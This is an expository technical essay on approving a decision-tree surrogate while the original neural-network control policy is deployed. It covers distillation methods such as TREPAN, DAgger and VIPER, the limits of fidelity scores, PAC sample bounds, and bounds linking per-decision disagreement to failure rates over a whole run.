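# Approving a surrogate decision tree while the original neural network is deployed

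## What is reviewed and what is deployed

In control engineering and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each observed state of a system to an action. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to heat only when the temperature is below 19 degrees. For harder tasks, such as keeping a group of drones from colliding or rerouting power around an overloaded line, engineers often train a neural network as the policy by letting it try actions in a simulator and rewarding good results. Such a network can perform well, but nobody can check it by reading it. Some developers therefore fit a decision tree to the network's behaviour, get reviewers to approve the tree, and then deploy the network. Whether approval of the tree is a reason to trust the network depends on how the two models are related.

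### Networks, trees and surrogates

Even fairly small neural networks are unreadable. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each to control a small simulated power grid. The connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule that a grid operator would recognise. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) write more generally, in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, that people cannot meaningfully interpret a network's parameters.

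A decision tree is a policy in a different format. Each internal node tests whether xᵢ ≤ t, where xᵢ is the i-th measurement and t is a fixed threshold, and each leaf holds an action. The search for a state's action starts at the root and goes left at each node if the state passes the test and right if it fails, until it reaches a leaf. As *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) points out, any such tree can also be written as a set of if-then rules, so most of what holds for trees here also holds for rule sets.

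In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted a seven-node decision tree from a trained controller for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The tree pushes right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. A reader can work out what this rule does in any state, even one no one has tried, and can also see that the rule is lopsided. The researchers traced the asymmetry to the cart's tendency to drift left at the start, which meant that states where it moved right were relatively unexplored.

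The developers obtained the tree by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In its simplest form, this involves running the network, recording the action it chooses in many states, and fitting a tree to the recorded pairs of state and action. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network in a form people can inspect. The usual measure of the imitation is fidelity, the share of states on which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. The disagreement rate, ε, is one minus the fidelity. Both numbers depend on the collection of states used to measure them. The review distribution is the collection on which the developers fitted the tree and measured its fidelity. A state is off-distribution if it appears rarely or never in that collection.

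Fidelity is measured one decision at a time. A deployed controller runs in closed loop, meaning that each action affects the states it meets next, so agreement on single decisions does not show how two policies compare in service. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that their tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, all of which had at least one heavily loaded power line. They then had each model control the simulated grid for 100 episodes of up to three weeks. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes and the network in 37. They suggest this is partly because the half-trained network still chose randomly among near-tied actions, while the tree always chooses the same action in a given state.

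The tree's survival record would have overstated the network's by 22 episodes in 100. This is good news for anyone who wants to run the grid with the tree, but a reason for caution when using the tree as evidence about the network.

### Why reviewers like trees

A tree has a branch for each contingency, like the operating procedures and treatment protocols that reviewers already know how to approve. In *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026), a network decides which data to collect from study participants at each measurement period. The researchers distil it into one shallow tree per period, which domain experts can carry out by hand, amend, or "put in a protocol document". The grid tree has a similar appeal because its first test checks which busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) a certain piece of equipment is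 connected to, and engineers already think about switching in those terms.

Some experimental evidence supports the preference. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, a longer paper on the same method, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) asked 46 graduate students with a machine-learning background to answer questions about a model using different summaries of it. The students did at least as well with extracted trees as with rule lists and decision sets. The trees were small, though; the one for predicting diabetes risk had 31 nodes.

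Trees that closely imitate a complicated network tend to be much larger. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks that steer a team of simulated drones into trees with 97.9% fidelity and about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. A tree of that size is too large for a person to read, but software can check it, which is mainly how Farooq and Iqbal use it. For human auditors, they propose extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. An auditor who works this way has read only part of a surrogate for the drone's controller, so saying that they "reviewed the policy" would overstate what they did.

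### Three designs

The value of the reviewers' work depends on what happens after they approve the tree. The simplest option is to deploy the tree itself. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) use a network only to train a tree, then prove properties of the tree and deploy it. For a toy version of the video game Pong, they set out to prove that the tree never loses. Their checker found a case in which it lost, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. A tree that imitates the network badly may play badly, but the proof still holds because it is about the tree that plays the game.

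In another design, the approved object is a simpler program that runs alongside the network and can override it. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, derive a short program from a network, prove the program safe, and use it as a run-time shield. When the network proposes an action that could lead to an unsafe state, the program's action replaces it.

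The design at issue here lies between these two. Reviewers inspect the tree, developers deploy the network, and the tree has no role once the system is running. In the first of their 2017 papers, Bastani, Kim and Bastani say that the user debugs the model by examining the tree, and then "the original model f can be deployed so that performance is not sacrificed". Farooq and Iqbal use the same design for drones, with a model checker doing most of the reviewing. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, but for explanation, with no approval involved. A language model turns one path through the tree into an English account of why the agent acted as it did, while the agent keeps following its original policy.

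Developers have two reasons to choose this design. The first is that the network can perform better than the tree. The seven-node cart-pole tree earned an average reward of 152.3 when it ran the cart, compared with 200 for the controller it came from. Mern and colleagues report that two earlier methods for distilling networks into trees also lost significant performance.

Researchers disagree about how often this choice is forced. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and reports never having encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box. The grid tree, which outperformed its teacher, fits that view. So do the trees of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, which matched their networks' perfect scores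 with fewer than 1,000 nodes. But a committee could not read a tree of several hundred nodes in an afternoon. Part of the disagreement may be about size, since a tree can often match the network or be short, but it is harder to achieve both at once.

The other reason is that reviewers and regulators want something they can inspect. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, says that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities. It cites guidance for insurance supervisors under which a firm's permission to deploy a complex system could depend on its deploying explainability tools alongside. The tools named in that guidance estimate how much each input influenced an output, but a surrogate tree meets the same demand. In *Annexe 3*, the UK's Information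 Commissioner's Office describes surrogates, "often a decision tree or rule list", as understandable proxies for opaque systems, and warns that they often miss interactions among the inputs.

The two reasons conflict. If the network performs better than the tree, it must act differently in at least some of the states it meets, because two policies that always choose the same action get the same results. The developer's reason for keeping the network depends on those states, but they are also states in which reviewers relying on the tree would mispredict what the network will do. If there are no such states, the developer could deploy the tree and lose nothing except perhaps some computing time.

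The design may still be reasonable. The differences might all be harmless, such as the network taking a slightly quicker route than the tree when both routes are safe, but somebody has to show that.

### The approval argument

In an invented example, a neural network controls a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, using sensor readings to decide whether to drive on or stop. The developers record the network's choices over some ordinary working days and distil them into a decision tree, whose top rule is "stop if the obstacle is nearer than 2 metres". The hospital's safety reviewers like the rule, and they find that the tree and the network choose the same action in every recorded state. The reviewers sign the approval, and the developers install the network.

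Let φ be the property the reviewers care about, in this case that the robot stops whenever an obstacle is nearer than 2 metres. Their reasoning, written out in full, has three premises:

1. The tree has property φ.
2. The tree and the network agree to degree 1 − ε on the review distribution.
3. That much agreement, on that distribution, is enough for φ to hold of the network in use.

Therefore, the network in use has φ.

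The reviewers established premise 1 by reading the tree and premise 2 by counting, which gave ε equal to zero on the recorded states. Nobody in the story did anything to establish premise 3, and most people who give this argument leave it out. Without it the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 is about a different model and premise 2 is about a particular collection of states. Premise 3 justifies transfer, the step from "the surrogate has this property" to "the network has it".

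How closely the tree and network must agree depends on the property being checked. Suppose the hospital only wanted to know that the robot keeps moving for most of its shift. A tree that easily passed this test would still be decent evidence about the network if the two disagreed in 1% of the states the robot meets. But the stopping rule applies to every state with a nearby obstacle, so the network breaks it by driving on in even one of them. A fidelity score weights states by how common they are in the record, regardless of whether they matter for φ.

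The research literature treats premise 3 in different ways. The paper that proposed deploying the original model presents it as an intuition that problems in the model should show up in the tree if the tree is a "sufficiently good approximation". The longer 2017 paper similarly requires that the approximation quality be good, and neither paper specifies how good. Both contain a convergence theorem showing that, with enough samples, the extracted tree will almost always agree with the tree that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. This does not show that the extracted tree approximates the network well, because even the tree built from unlimited data is limited in size and can differ from the network.

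After checking the trees, Farooq and Iqbal tested whether the result transferred to the original networks by running them through 10,000 simulated episodes. The model checker had calculated a 0.3% probability of collision for the trees, and the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes. This is evidence for premise 3, but Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the drones began from random positions, as they had in training, and that clustered or adversarial starts could give different results. The 97.9% fidelity score could not have supplied this evidence, which came from running the networks.

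Zhu and colleagues write that a safety proof for the simpler program "does not automatically lift" to the network, because the network may behave in ways that the program does not capture. They therefore keep the program running beside the network after the proof is done.

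## How a tree is extracted and what fidelity measures

Premise 2 of the approval argument, the measured agreement between tree and network, depends on how the developers extracted the tree and where they got the states for the measurement. Two developers could extract different trees from the same network and get different fidelity scores without either making a mistake.

### Growing a tree by querying the network

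An ordinary tree-learning program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. At each node it tries many tests of the form xᵢ ≤ t, keeps the one that best separates the examples by label, and repeats this on each of the two resulting groups. The groups shrink quickly, so the tests near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few examples.

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that this shortage disappears when the labels come from a network, because the network can label any input. Their program, TREPAN, generates new inputs as needed. To choose a test for a node, it collects the conditions on the path from the root to that node, draws random inputs that satisfy them, and has the network classify each one. In their experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test.

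TREPAN also has a rule for where to grow the tree next. It expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A node that 20% of inputs reach, and where the tree is wrong 10% of the time, scores 0.02. A node that 1% of inputs reach, and where the tree is wrong half the time, scores only 0.005 and has to wait. If the program hits its size limit first, the second node stays as bad as it was. This is a sensible way to raise the overall score, but a safety reviewer may care more about the second node.

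With a limit of 15 internal nodes, the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples across four classification tasks. The lowest figure came from a task about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. On that task, the tree gave the correct answer for 87.6% of test examples, slightly more often than it gave the network's answer. Accuracy and fidelity are different measurements, and a reviewer told only that a surrogate is "87.6% accurate" does not know how often it agrees with the network.

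TREPAN fits its trees partly on made-up inputs that may never occur. It generates them by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, ignoring correlations between features, so a made-up heart patient might combine readings that no real patient has. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, so they scored the trees on different inputs from those used to fit them.

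### Whose states go into the data

For a controller, the states the system passes through while it runs are a more natural source of inputs, but they depend on which policy is in control.

The simplest form of distillation trains the tree on a record of the network's own runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how an imitator trained this way can compound its mistakes once it controls the system. Its first mistake can put the system in a state unlike any in the record. Because the imitator wasn't trained on such states, it is more likely to make another mistake there, which can move the system further from the record.

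Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They tested it on tasks such as steering a car in a video game by imitating a human player. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Run the expert, record the states it visits and its action in each, and fit an imitator to the record.
2. Run the imitator. For every state it visits, record the action that the expert would have taken there.
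3. Add these pairs to the earlier ones and fit a new imitator to the whole dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then keep the imitator that does best in validation.

In step 2 the imitator is in control and the expert only supplies labels. The dataset therefore includes the situations that the imitator's mistakes lead to, along with the actions the expert would take to recover. A human expert would find this labeling tedious, but a network can label a million states automatically.

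VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper on verifiable reinforcement learning, is DAgger with a decision tree as the imitator and one important addition. DAgger treats all mistakes alike, whereas a network trained by reinforcement learning often comes with estimates of what each mistake would cost. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the system takes action a in state s and the network makes every decision after that. Let V(s) be the total if the network makes the decision in s as well. VIPER gives each state the weight

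w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the loss from taking the worst available action once and then handing control back to the network. In cart-pole, if the pole is upright and nearly still, the network can recover from one bad push, so the weight is close to zero. If the pole is about to tip past the point of recovery, one bad push forfeits all the remaining reward.

The full algorithm has these steps:

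1. Start with an empty dataset and put the network in control.
2. Run the policy that is in control for M episodes.
3. Label every state visited with the network's action, and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the dataset, choosing each pair with probability proportional to w(s).
5. Fit a tree to that training set with CART, a standard tree-learning program, and put the new tree in control.
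6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N trees, and return the one that does best in cross-validation.

If a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which may or may not match how serious a mistake would be.

The weighting seems to make trees much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on the states where mistakes do the most harm. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting together.

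For Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes each. The network was in control only in the first round, so a tree was in control for 790 of the 800 episodes. This is the right way to train a tree that will play the game itself, which is VIPER's purpose. It is less clearly right when the network will be in control and the tree is only for reviewers to read. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) object in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that some of the states added this way "might never be encountered by the teacher but affect the tree's structure". A tree with a limited number of nodes may use some of them for situations that only a tree that plays badly would reach.

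Li and colleagues also measured the effect by comparing the states visited in Pong using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. VIPER's tree had a discrepancy of 0.3445. Their own method, which collects data only while the network is in control, produced a tree that played about as well and had a discrepancy of 0.0871.

Collecting data only from the network's runs can still produce a tree that performs poorly. When Li and colleagues restricted VIPER in this way, they reported that its fidelity held up, but it scored −7.6 in Pong, compared with 21.0 for the standard version. Whether this matters depends on what the reviewers do with the tree. If they only read it, they need it to match the network in the states the network will encounter, and how well the tree itself plays doesn't matter. If they simulate the tree, or give it to a model checker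 that follows its decisions step by step, they are studying the tree's own runs, and a tree that plays badly will reach states the network would have avoided. The developers ought to know how reviewers will use the tree before they choose the training states.

A tree can behave differently from its network even when both get perfect test scores. In Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong, the network and a 31-node tree both earned the maximum score over their test games. A checker later found that the tree loses when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The network did not have this fault, so it would have been a mistake to reject the network because of it, though Bastani and colleagues cannot tell whether the network has other losing cases. They also found that they could repair the tree by adding a node at the top that chooses a safer action in the troublesome region, but this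 repair has no effect if the network plays the game.

### The formula and its subscript

As a formula, the fidelity of a tree T to a network N on a probability distribution D over states is

Fid_D(T, N) = Pr[T(s) = N(s)], with s drawn from D.

Developers estimate fidelity by drawing n states from D and dividing the number of matches between the tree and the network by n. The choice of D can greatly change the result.

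The hospital robot's tree and network might always agree when the corridor is clear but agree only 60% of the time when an obstacle is within 2 metres. If such obstacles appear in 1% of the states recorded on ordinary days, fidelity is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6, or 99.6%. If the developers instead build a test set in which half of the states have a nearby obstacle, fidelity for the same tree and network is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%.

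A high fidelity score can also be easy to achieve. If the network drives on in 99% of recorded states, a tree with a single leaf that always outputs "drive on" has 99% fidelity but no rule for stopping. Any reported fidelity should be compared with the score of the best single-leaf tree on the same states.

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) measured agreement in two ways. When the state had only a few measurements, it compared the two policies at every point on an even grid of possible values. Otherwise it used held-out states from the network's own runs. The cart-pole grid placed the cart up to 2.4 units from the centre of the track, although every run began within 0.05 of the centre and good controllers probably never went near most of the grid. For some kinds of tree, agreement on the grid had no obvious relation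 to how well the tree balanced the pole. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this may be because many grid states rarely occur in actual runs.

A grid is still useful to reviewers because it includes unusual states that would be missing from a record of ordinary operation. But it quickly becomes impractical as the number of measurements grows. With ten values per measurement, cart-pole's four measurements give 10,000 states, and twenty measurements would give 10²⁰.

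Training often alters the distribution too. Dahlin and colleagues balanced their training data so that each action appeared equally often, which stops the tree from ignoring rare actions, and VIPER resamples its data by w(s). Both steps are reasonable, but a fidelity score computed on the altered data measures agreement on a mixture of states that no system will meet in service. The same question about D applies to the 97.9% fidelity of the drone trees.

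### High agreement with no reward

Fidelity can rank two surrogates in the wrong order even if D is exactly the distribution of states encountered in deployment. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a small example (their Theorem 2.3).

The example is a row of positions numbered from −9 to 9, and a run starts at position 0. The available moves are left and right, plus "down" at position −8, which leads to a prize of 30. Position 9 has a prize of 30 − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Here α is 0.5, so the prize is 29.5. Position −9 has no prize. A run ends after a prize, a step off either end, an attempt at an unavailable move, or 30 decisions.

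The network plays perfectly. It walks left from the start to position −8, goes down and collects 30. If it were to the right of the start, at position 5 for instance, it would still walk to the larger prize, because it has enough time.

Now suppose that only two surrogates are available, "always go left" and "always go right". Each visits ten positions before its run ends.

| Surrogate | Positions visited | Agreement with the network there | Reward |
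|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 to −9 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 to 9 | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The "always left" policy matches the network everywhere except at position −8, where it moves past the exit. The "always right" policy matches the network only at the last position but receives almost as much reward as the network.

The loss from each disagreement explains the result. In any state s, the loss from the surrogate's action a is V(s) − Q(s, a), the reward lost by taking that action once and then letting the network continue. When "always right" steps right from any position from 0 to 7, the loss is zero, because the network could still turn round and reach the larger prize. Only the step from 8 to 9 loses reward, in the amount of 0.5. "Always left" disagrees with the network only at −8, where it loses the full 30. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over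 the states a surrogate visits, equal the difference between the network's total reward and the surrogate's. Here they add up to 0.5 and 30, which are the two shortfalls.

The contrast is greater in a longer row. With 99 positions on each side of the start, "always left" visits 100 positions, agrees with the network in 99 of them, and still earns nothing.

Bastani and colleagues use the example to argue that training should weight a tree's mistakes by how much reward they lose. That seems right for a tree that will be deployed. It is less suited to a tree that reviewers will read to learn about the network, because the surrogate that loses less reward in this example is "always right", which would lead a reviewer to expect the network to set off in the wrong direction. A reviewer who read "always left" would predict nearly all of the network's moves but miss the one that earns the reward.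 Neither tree describes the network adequately, and a tree with one extra test, for position −8, would be better than both.

VIPER's resampling is also cruder than the costs in the theorem. The weight w(s) is based on the worst available action, whatever action the tree would take. In the example, trying to go down anywhere except at −8 ends the run with nothing, so every position from 0 to −8 has the same weight of 30, and the critical state gets no extra weight. Li and colleagues similarly criticize VIPER for separating right actions from wrong ones without distinguishing among the wrong ones. Their method scores each action separately. The Pong results suggest that VIPER's weights are still useful in practice, perhaps because in many games no action does much harm in most states.

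### How many samples support a fidelity figure

A fidelity score from a finite sample might be high by chance. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate how many samples are enough to make this unlikely. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means the tree disagrees with the network at a rate of at most ε, and "probably" means the procedure yields such a tree with probability at least 1 − δ. Their program, TREPAC, has the network label a random sample of inputs and then grows a tree that fits the labels.

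The main case, in which the tree matches the network on every sample, has a short proof. Let C be the number of different trees the program could return.

Consider one candidate tree whose true disagreement rate is greater than ε. It matches the network on a single random state with probability less than 1 − ε, so it matches on all of m independent states with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most C such bad trees. The probability that at least one of them matches on the whole sample is therefore at most C × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

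m ≥ ln(C/δ) / ε.

Suppose a tree has seven tests arranged in three full levels. The program chooses each test from 200 possibilities and gives each of the eight leaves one of three actions, so there are 200⁷ × 3⁸ possible trees, or about 10²⁰. With C = 10²⁰, a disagreement rate of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires m to be at least ln(2 × 10²¹)/0.01, or about 4,900 samples. Because m depends on the logarithm of C, squaring the number of trees to 10⁴⁰ raises the requirement only to about 9,500.

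Ozaki and colleagues also give a version for trees that miss up to r of the samples:

m ≥ ln(C(r + 1) / (δ × εʳ)) / ε + r.

When r = 0, this is the formula above. For larger r, the printed proof omits the number of ways the misses can be spread over the sample, so the r = 0 case is the one to rely on.

They tried the method on language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, region and occupation. The trees made the models' stereotypes easy to see, with "nurse" leading to "she" and "boxer" to "he". But only 360 different sentences were possible, and for trees with 18 internal nodes the bound required 329 samples to guarantee a disagreement rate of at most 20%. Querying the model on all 360 sentences would take only slightly more effort and give the exact fidelity. The bound is more useful when there are too many possible states to list, as there are for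 most controllers.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, and this limit matters for approval. If the developers sampled the robot's states on quiet weekdays, the 1% ceiling is guaranteed only for quiet weekdays.

The other assumption, which learning theorists call realizability, is that one of the candidate trees equals the network. This guarantees that a tree with no misses exists for the program to find. But a readable tree will rarely equal a neural network, and if every tree of the permitted size misses some samples, the r = 0 bound does not apply to any of them.

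A held-out test avoids this assumption. The developers first finish the tree, by any method, and then compare it with the network on states that were not used to make it. The factor C disappears because there is only one tree to consider. Agreement on all of 299 fresh independent states is enough to support the same claim of at most 1% disagreement with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The original 4,900 samples were needed because the tree was checked on the same data that had guided the choice among 10²⁰ candidates.

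The held-out test also works when the models sometimes disagree. If they differ on 2% of 10,000 fresh states, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the true disagreement rate below about 3.2%, again with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require assuming that the network is equivalent to a tree.

Both calculations need independent samples, but a controller's consecutive states in one run are nearly identical, so 10,000 states from 20 runs carry much less information than 10,000 states each taken from a separate run. Dahlin and colleagues report trees that matched a network almost perfectly on held-out frames from a car-racing game. The car started every episode at the same point and drove a single track in most of the tests, so the held-out frames were probably very similar to the training frames. Drawing one state at random from each of many runs would be slower, but the samples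 would be independent.

A 1% limit on disagreement is just loose enough to admit "always left" on the longer row, because that policy misses the exit in one state out of a hundred.

### The price of a closer match

Developers can usually raise fidelity by letting the tree grow. In the car-racing tests, trees needed a depth of 16 to match the network almost perfectly on single tracks, and a depth of 20 to exceed 99% fidelity on three tracks together. The inputs were 96 × 96 pixel images, so each test in these trees compares one pixel's brightness with a threshold. A path of twenty such tests would mean little to a safety reviewer, even though it is technically a rule.

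Much of the growth comes from testing only one measurement at a time. Suppose a network takes two measurements, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and brakes whenever x + y > 1. The boundary between its two actions is a diagonal line. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can have only vertical and horizontal boundaries, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase. If it cuts the square into n equal columns and uses the best threshold in each, it disagrees with the network on 1/(4n) of the square. Matching this single inequality with 99% fidelity on evenly spread states therefore takes 25 columns and 49 tests, and 99.9% takes 250 columns and 499 tests.

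Bastani and colleagues found the same tradeoff between size and performance when they measured trees by reward. In Pong, VIPER needed 31 nodes to break even with the opponent, 127 to reach a score of 20, and 769 for the perfect 21. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than its network (4,014 versus 4,189). Better methods for fitting trees can reduce this tradeoff somewhat. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents evidence that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, are not the best available for their size. The largest trees are still unreadable, like those for the drones. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls deep VIPER trees explainable, because a computer can list the conditions behind any action, but not interpretable.

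Node counts can also make a tree look simpler than it is. TREPAN allows tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", and one of its trees had 36 conditions in 10 nodes.

The extreme case of this trade-off is a tree with perfect fidelity in every state, and *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to construct one. The construction is simplest for networks built from ReLU units, which are very common. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on for a given input, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the original measurements.

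The equivalent tree tests the units one at a time. The root checks whether the first unit's weighted sum is positive, the next level checks the second unit's, and so on through the layers. The weighted sums in later layers depend on which earlier units are on, which the earlier tests have already determined. Each leaf holds the linear formula for its own pattern of on and off units. For a controller that picks among several actions, each leaf holds one formula per action, and the tree selects the action with the highest value.

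If the premises of the approval argument were about this tree, the approval would transfer to the network automatically, since the disagreement rate between the two is zero on every distribution. But the tree's size is a problem, because a network with d hidden units gives a tree with 2ᵈ leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already produces 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. A ReLU network the size of the power-grid controller, with 512 hidden units, would give around 10¹⁵⁴ leaves.

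Many of these leaves cannot be reached because their conditions contradict each other. Aytekin trained a tiny network with four hidden units to compute y = x² and converted it into a tree with 16 leaves. One path tested whether x < 0.32 after establishing that x < −1.16, so its "no" branch could never be reached. Removing such branches left five leaves, each with a formula such as 2.37x − 0.50. The cleaned tree is readable, and it shows that the network never learned that x² is symmetric about zero. It also shows that the outermost formulas continue in a straight line forever, so the network's answers get worse as x moves beyond the range of the training data.

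Pruning helps less with realistic networks. By a standard result in geometry, 64 flat boundaries can divide a four-dimensional space into at most 679,121 regions. So for a cart-pole controller with a single layer of 64 units, removing every contradictory path could still leave hundreds of thousands of leaves. The individual tests are also harder to read. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes a newer conversion method whose tests can combine several features at once. With twenty measurements, a single test could be a sum of twenty terms with arbitrary-looking coefficients.

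In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee go from tree to network and show that M neurons can represent a tree with slanted splits and 2ᴹ leaves. The network can be much more compact than the tree because its branches share weights, whereas the tree needs a copy of those weights in every branch.

Aytekin also mentions shrinking the exact tree by deleting the leaves that no training example reaches and treating any input that would land there as invalid, if the application permits. Even another of his toy networks, with only two inputs, had such leaves. A deployed controller usually can't reject a state as invalid and decline to act, and deleting these leaves removes the part of the tree that shows what the network does off-distribution.

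## From agreement on single decisions to safety over a whole run

Most of the properties that reviewers approve concern whole runs. A hospital wants to know the chance that its robot will hit someone at any point in a shift. A simple bound connects such properties to the disagreement rate. Let the horizon, H, be the number of decisions in a run, and let p_T and p_N be the chances that a run includes a failure when the tree or the network is in control. If the two disagree at rate ε, then

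p_N ≤ p_T + H × ε.

The proof settles which states ε has to come from, and it also explains why the bound is so weak.

### Two runs with the same luck

The proof compares two copies of the hospital corridor, one where the tree drives the robot and one where the network does. Both robots start in the same place and encounter the same chance events, so if a door opens at noon in one corridor, it opens at noon in the other. If either policy makes random choices, both draw on the same random numbers. Mathematicians call this pairing a coupling, and it exists only in the proof.

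1. While the two policies choose the same actions, the two corridors stay identical, because the same state, action and luck produce the same next state.
2. If the policies agree at every decision, the two runs are the same run, and the network fails only if the tree fails.
3. The network can therefore fail where the tree succeeds only in a run with at least one disagreement. Let ρ be the chance of such a run. Then p_N ≤ p_T + ρ.
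4. Any run with a disagreement has a first one. The chance that it comes at decision h is at most ε_h, the chance of a disagreement at that decision. Adding these up over the run gives ρ ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_H, which is H × ε if ε is the average over the H decisions.

Swapping the two policies gives the same limit in the other direction, so the two failure rates differ by at most ρ.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on training policies in small steps, uses the same coupling but assumes that the chance of disagreement is at most α in every state. The chance of any disagreement in t decisions is then at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. This assumption doesn't help with a tree and a network that never randomise, because their chance of disagreement in any given state is either 0 or 1. The developers have only an average rate, and the chance of any disagreement in a run can then equal H × ε exactly,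 which happens when no run contains more than one disagreement.

### Whose states count

The first disagreement happens in a state that both robots have reached, so it shows up whichever policy is in control. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that ρ, the chance of at least one disagreement during a run, is the same whether the tree or the network is in control. Any run on which the two policies agree throughout is equally likely under either of them, so the total probability of such runs, 1 − ρ, is also the same.

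The average rate ε can still differ a great deal between the two sets of runs. Suppose that in one run out of 100, at decision 10 of 200, a robot meets a parked trolley. The network steers the robot left around it. The tree steers the robot right, into a side ward, where it disagrees with the network at every remaining decision. The two agree everywhere else. On the network's runs, they disagree an average of 0.01 times per run, so H × ε is 1%. On the tree's runs, each run that enters the ward has 191 disagreements, so H × ε is 1.91, which is useless as a limit on a probability because it exceeds 1. Both figures are valid upper limits on ρ, which is 1%, so the developers may use the smaller one.

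The proof requires the developers to count disagreements on states from actual runs of the tree or the network, which rules out VIPER's weighted training data, an evenly spaced grid of states and a dataset balanced by action. The runs must also start the way runs will start in deployment. The proof still works if the network has a memory of earlier observations, because the two runs share a history up to the first disagreement. But the developers then have to count disagreements along complete runs, since the network lacks that memory when it is shown a state in isolation.

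The same reasoning applies to properties that come in degrees, such as total reward. Foster and colleagues show that if a run's total reward lies between 0 and R, the two policies' expected totals differ by at most R × ρ. A failure probability is the case where R = 1. If every decision can cost up to 1, then R = H and the limit becomes H² × ε. This is the quadratic loss that Ross and colleagues give for imitators trained only on an expert's states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives it from the timing of the first mistake, because a mistake at decision t can spoil all H − t + 1 decisions from t onward. With H = 200 and ε = 0.0001, failure rates differ by at most 2 percentage points, while expected total costs could differ by as much as 4 out of a possible 200.

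With 99% fidelity over 200 decisions, H × ε is 2, which is uninformative as an upper limit because a probability can never exceed 1. Reducing H × ε to 1% would require 99.995% fidelity.

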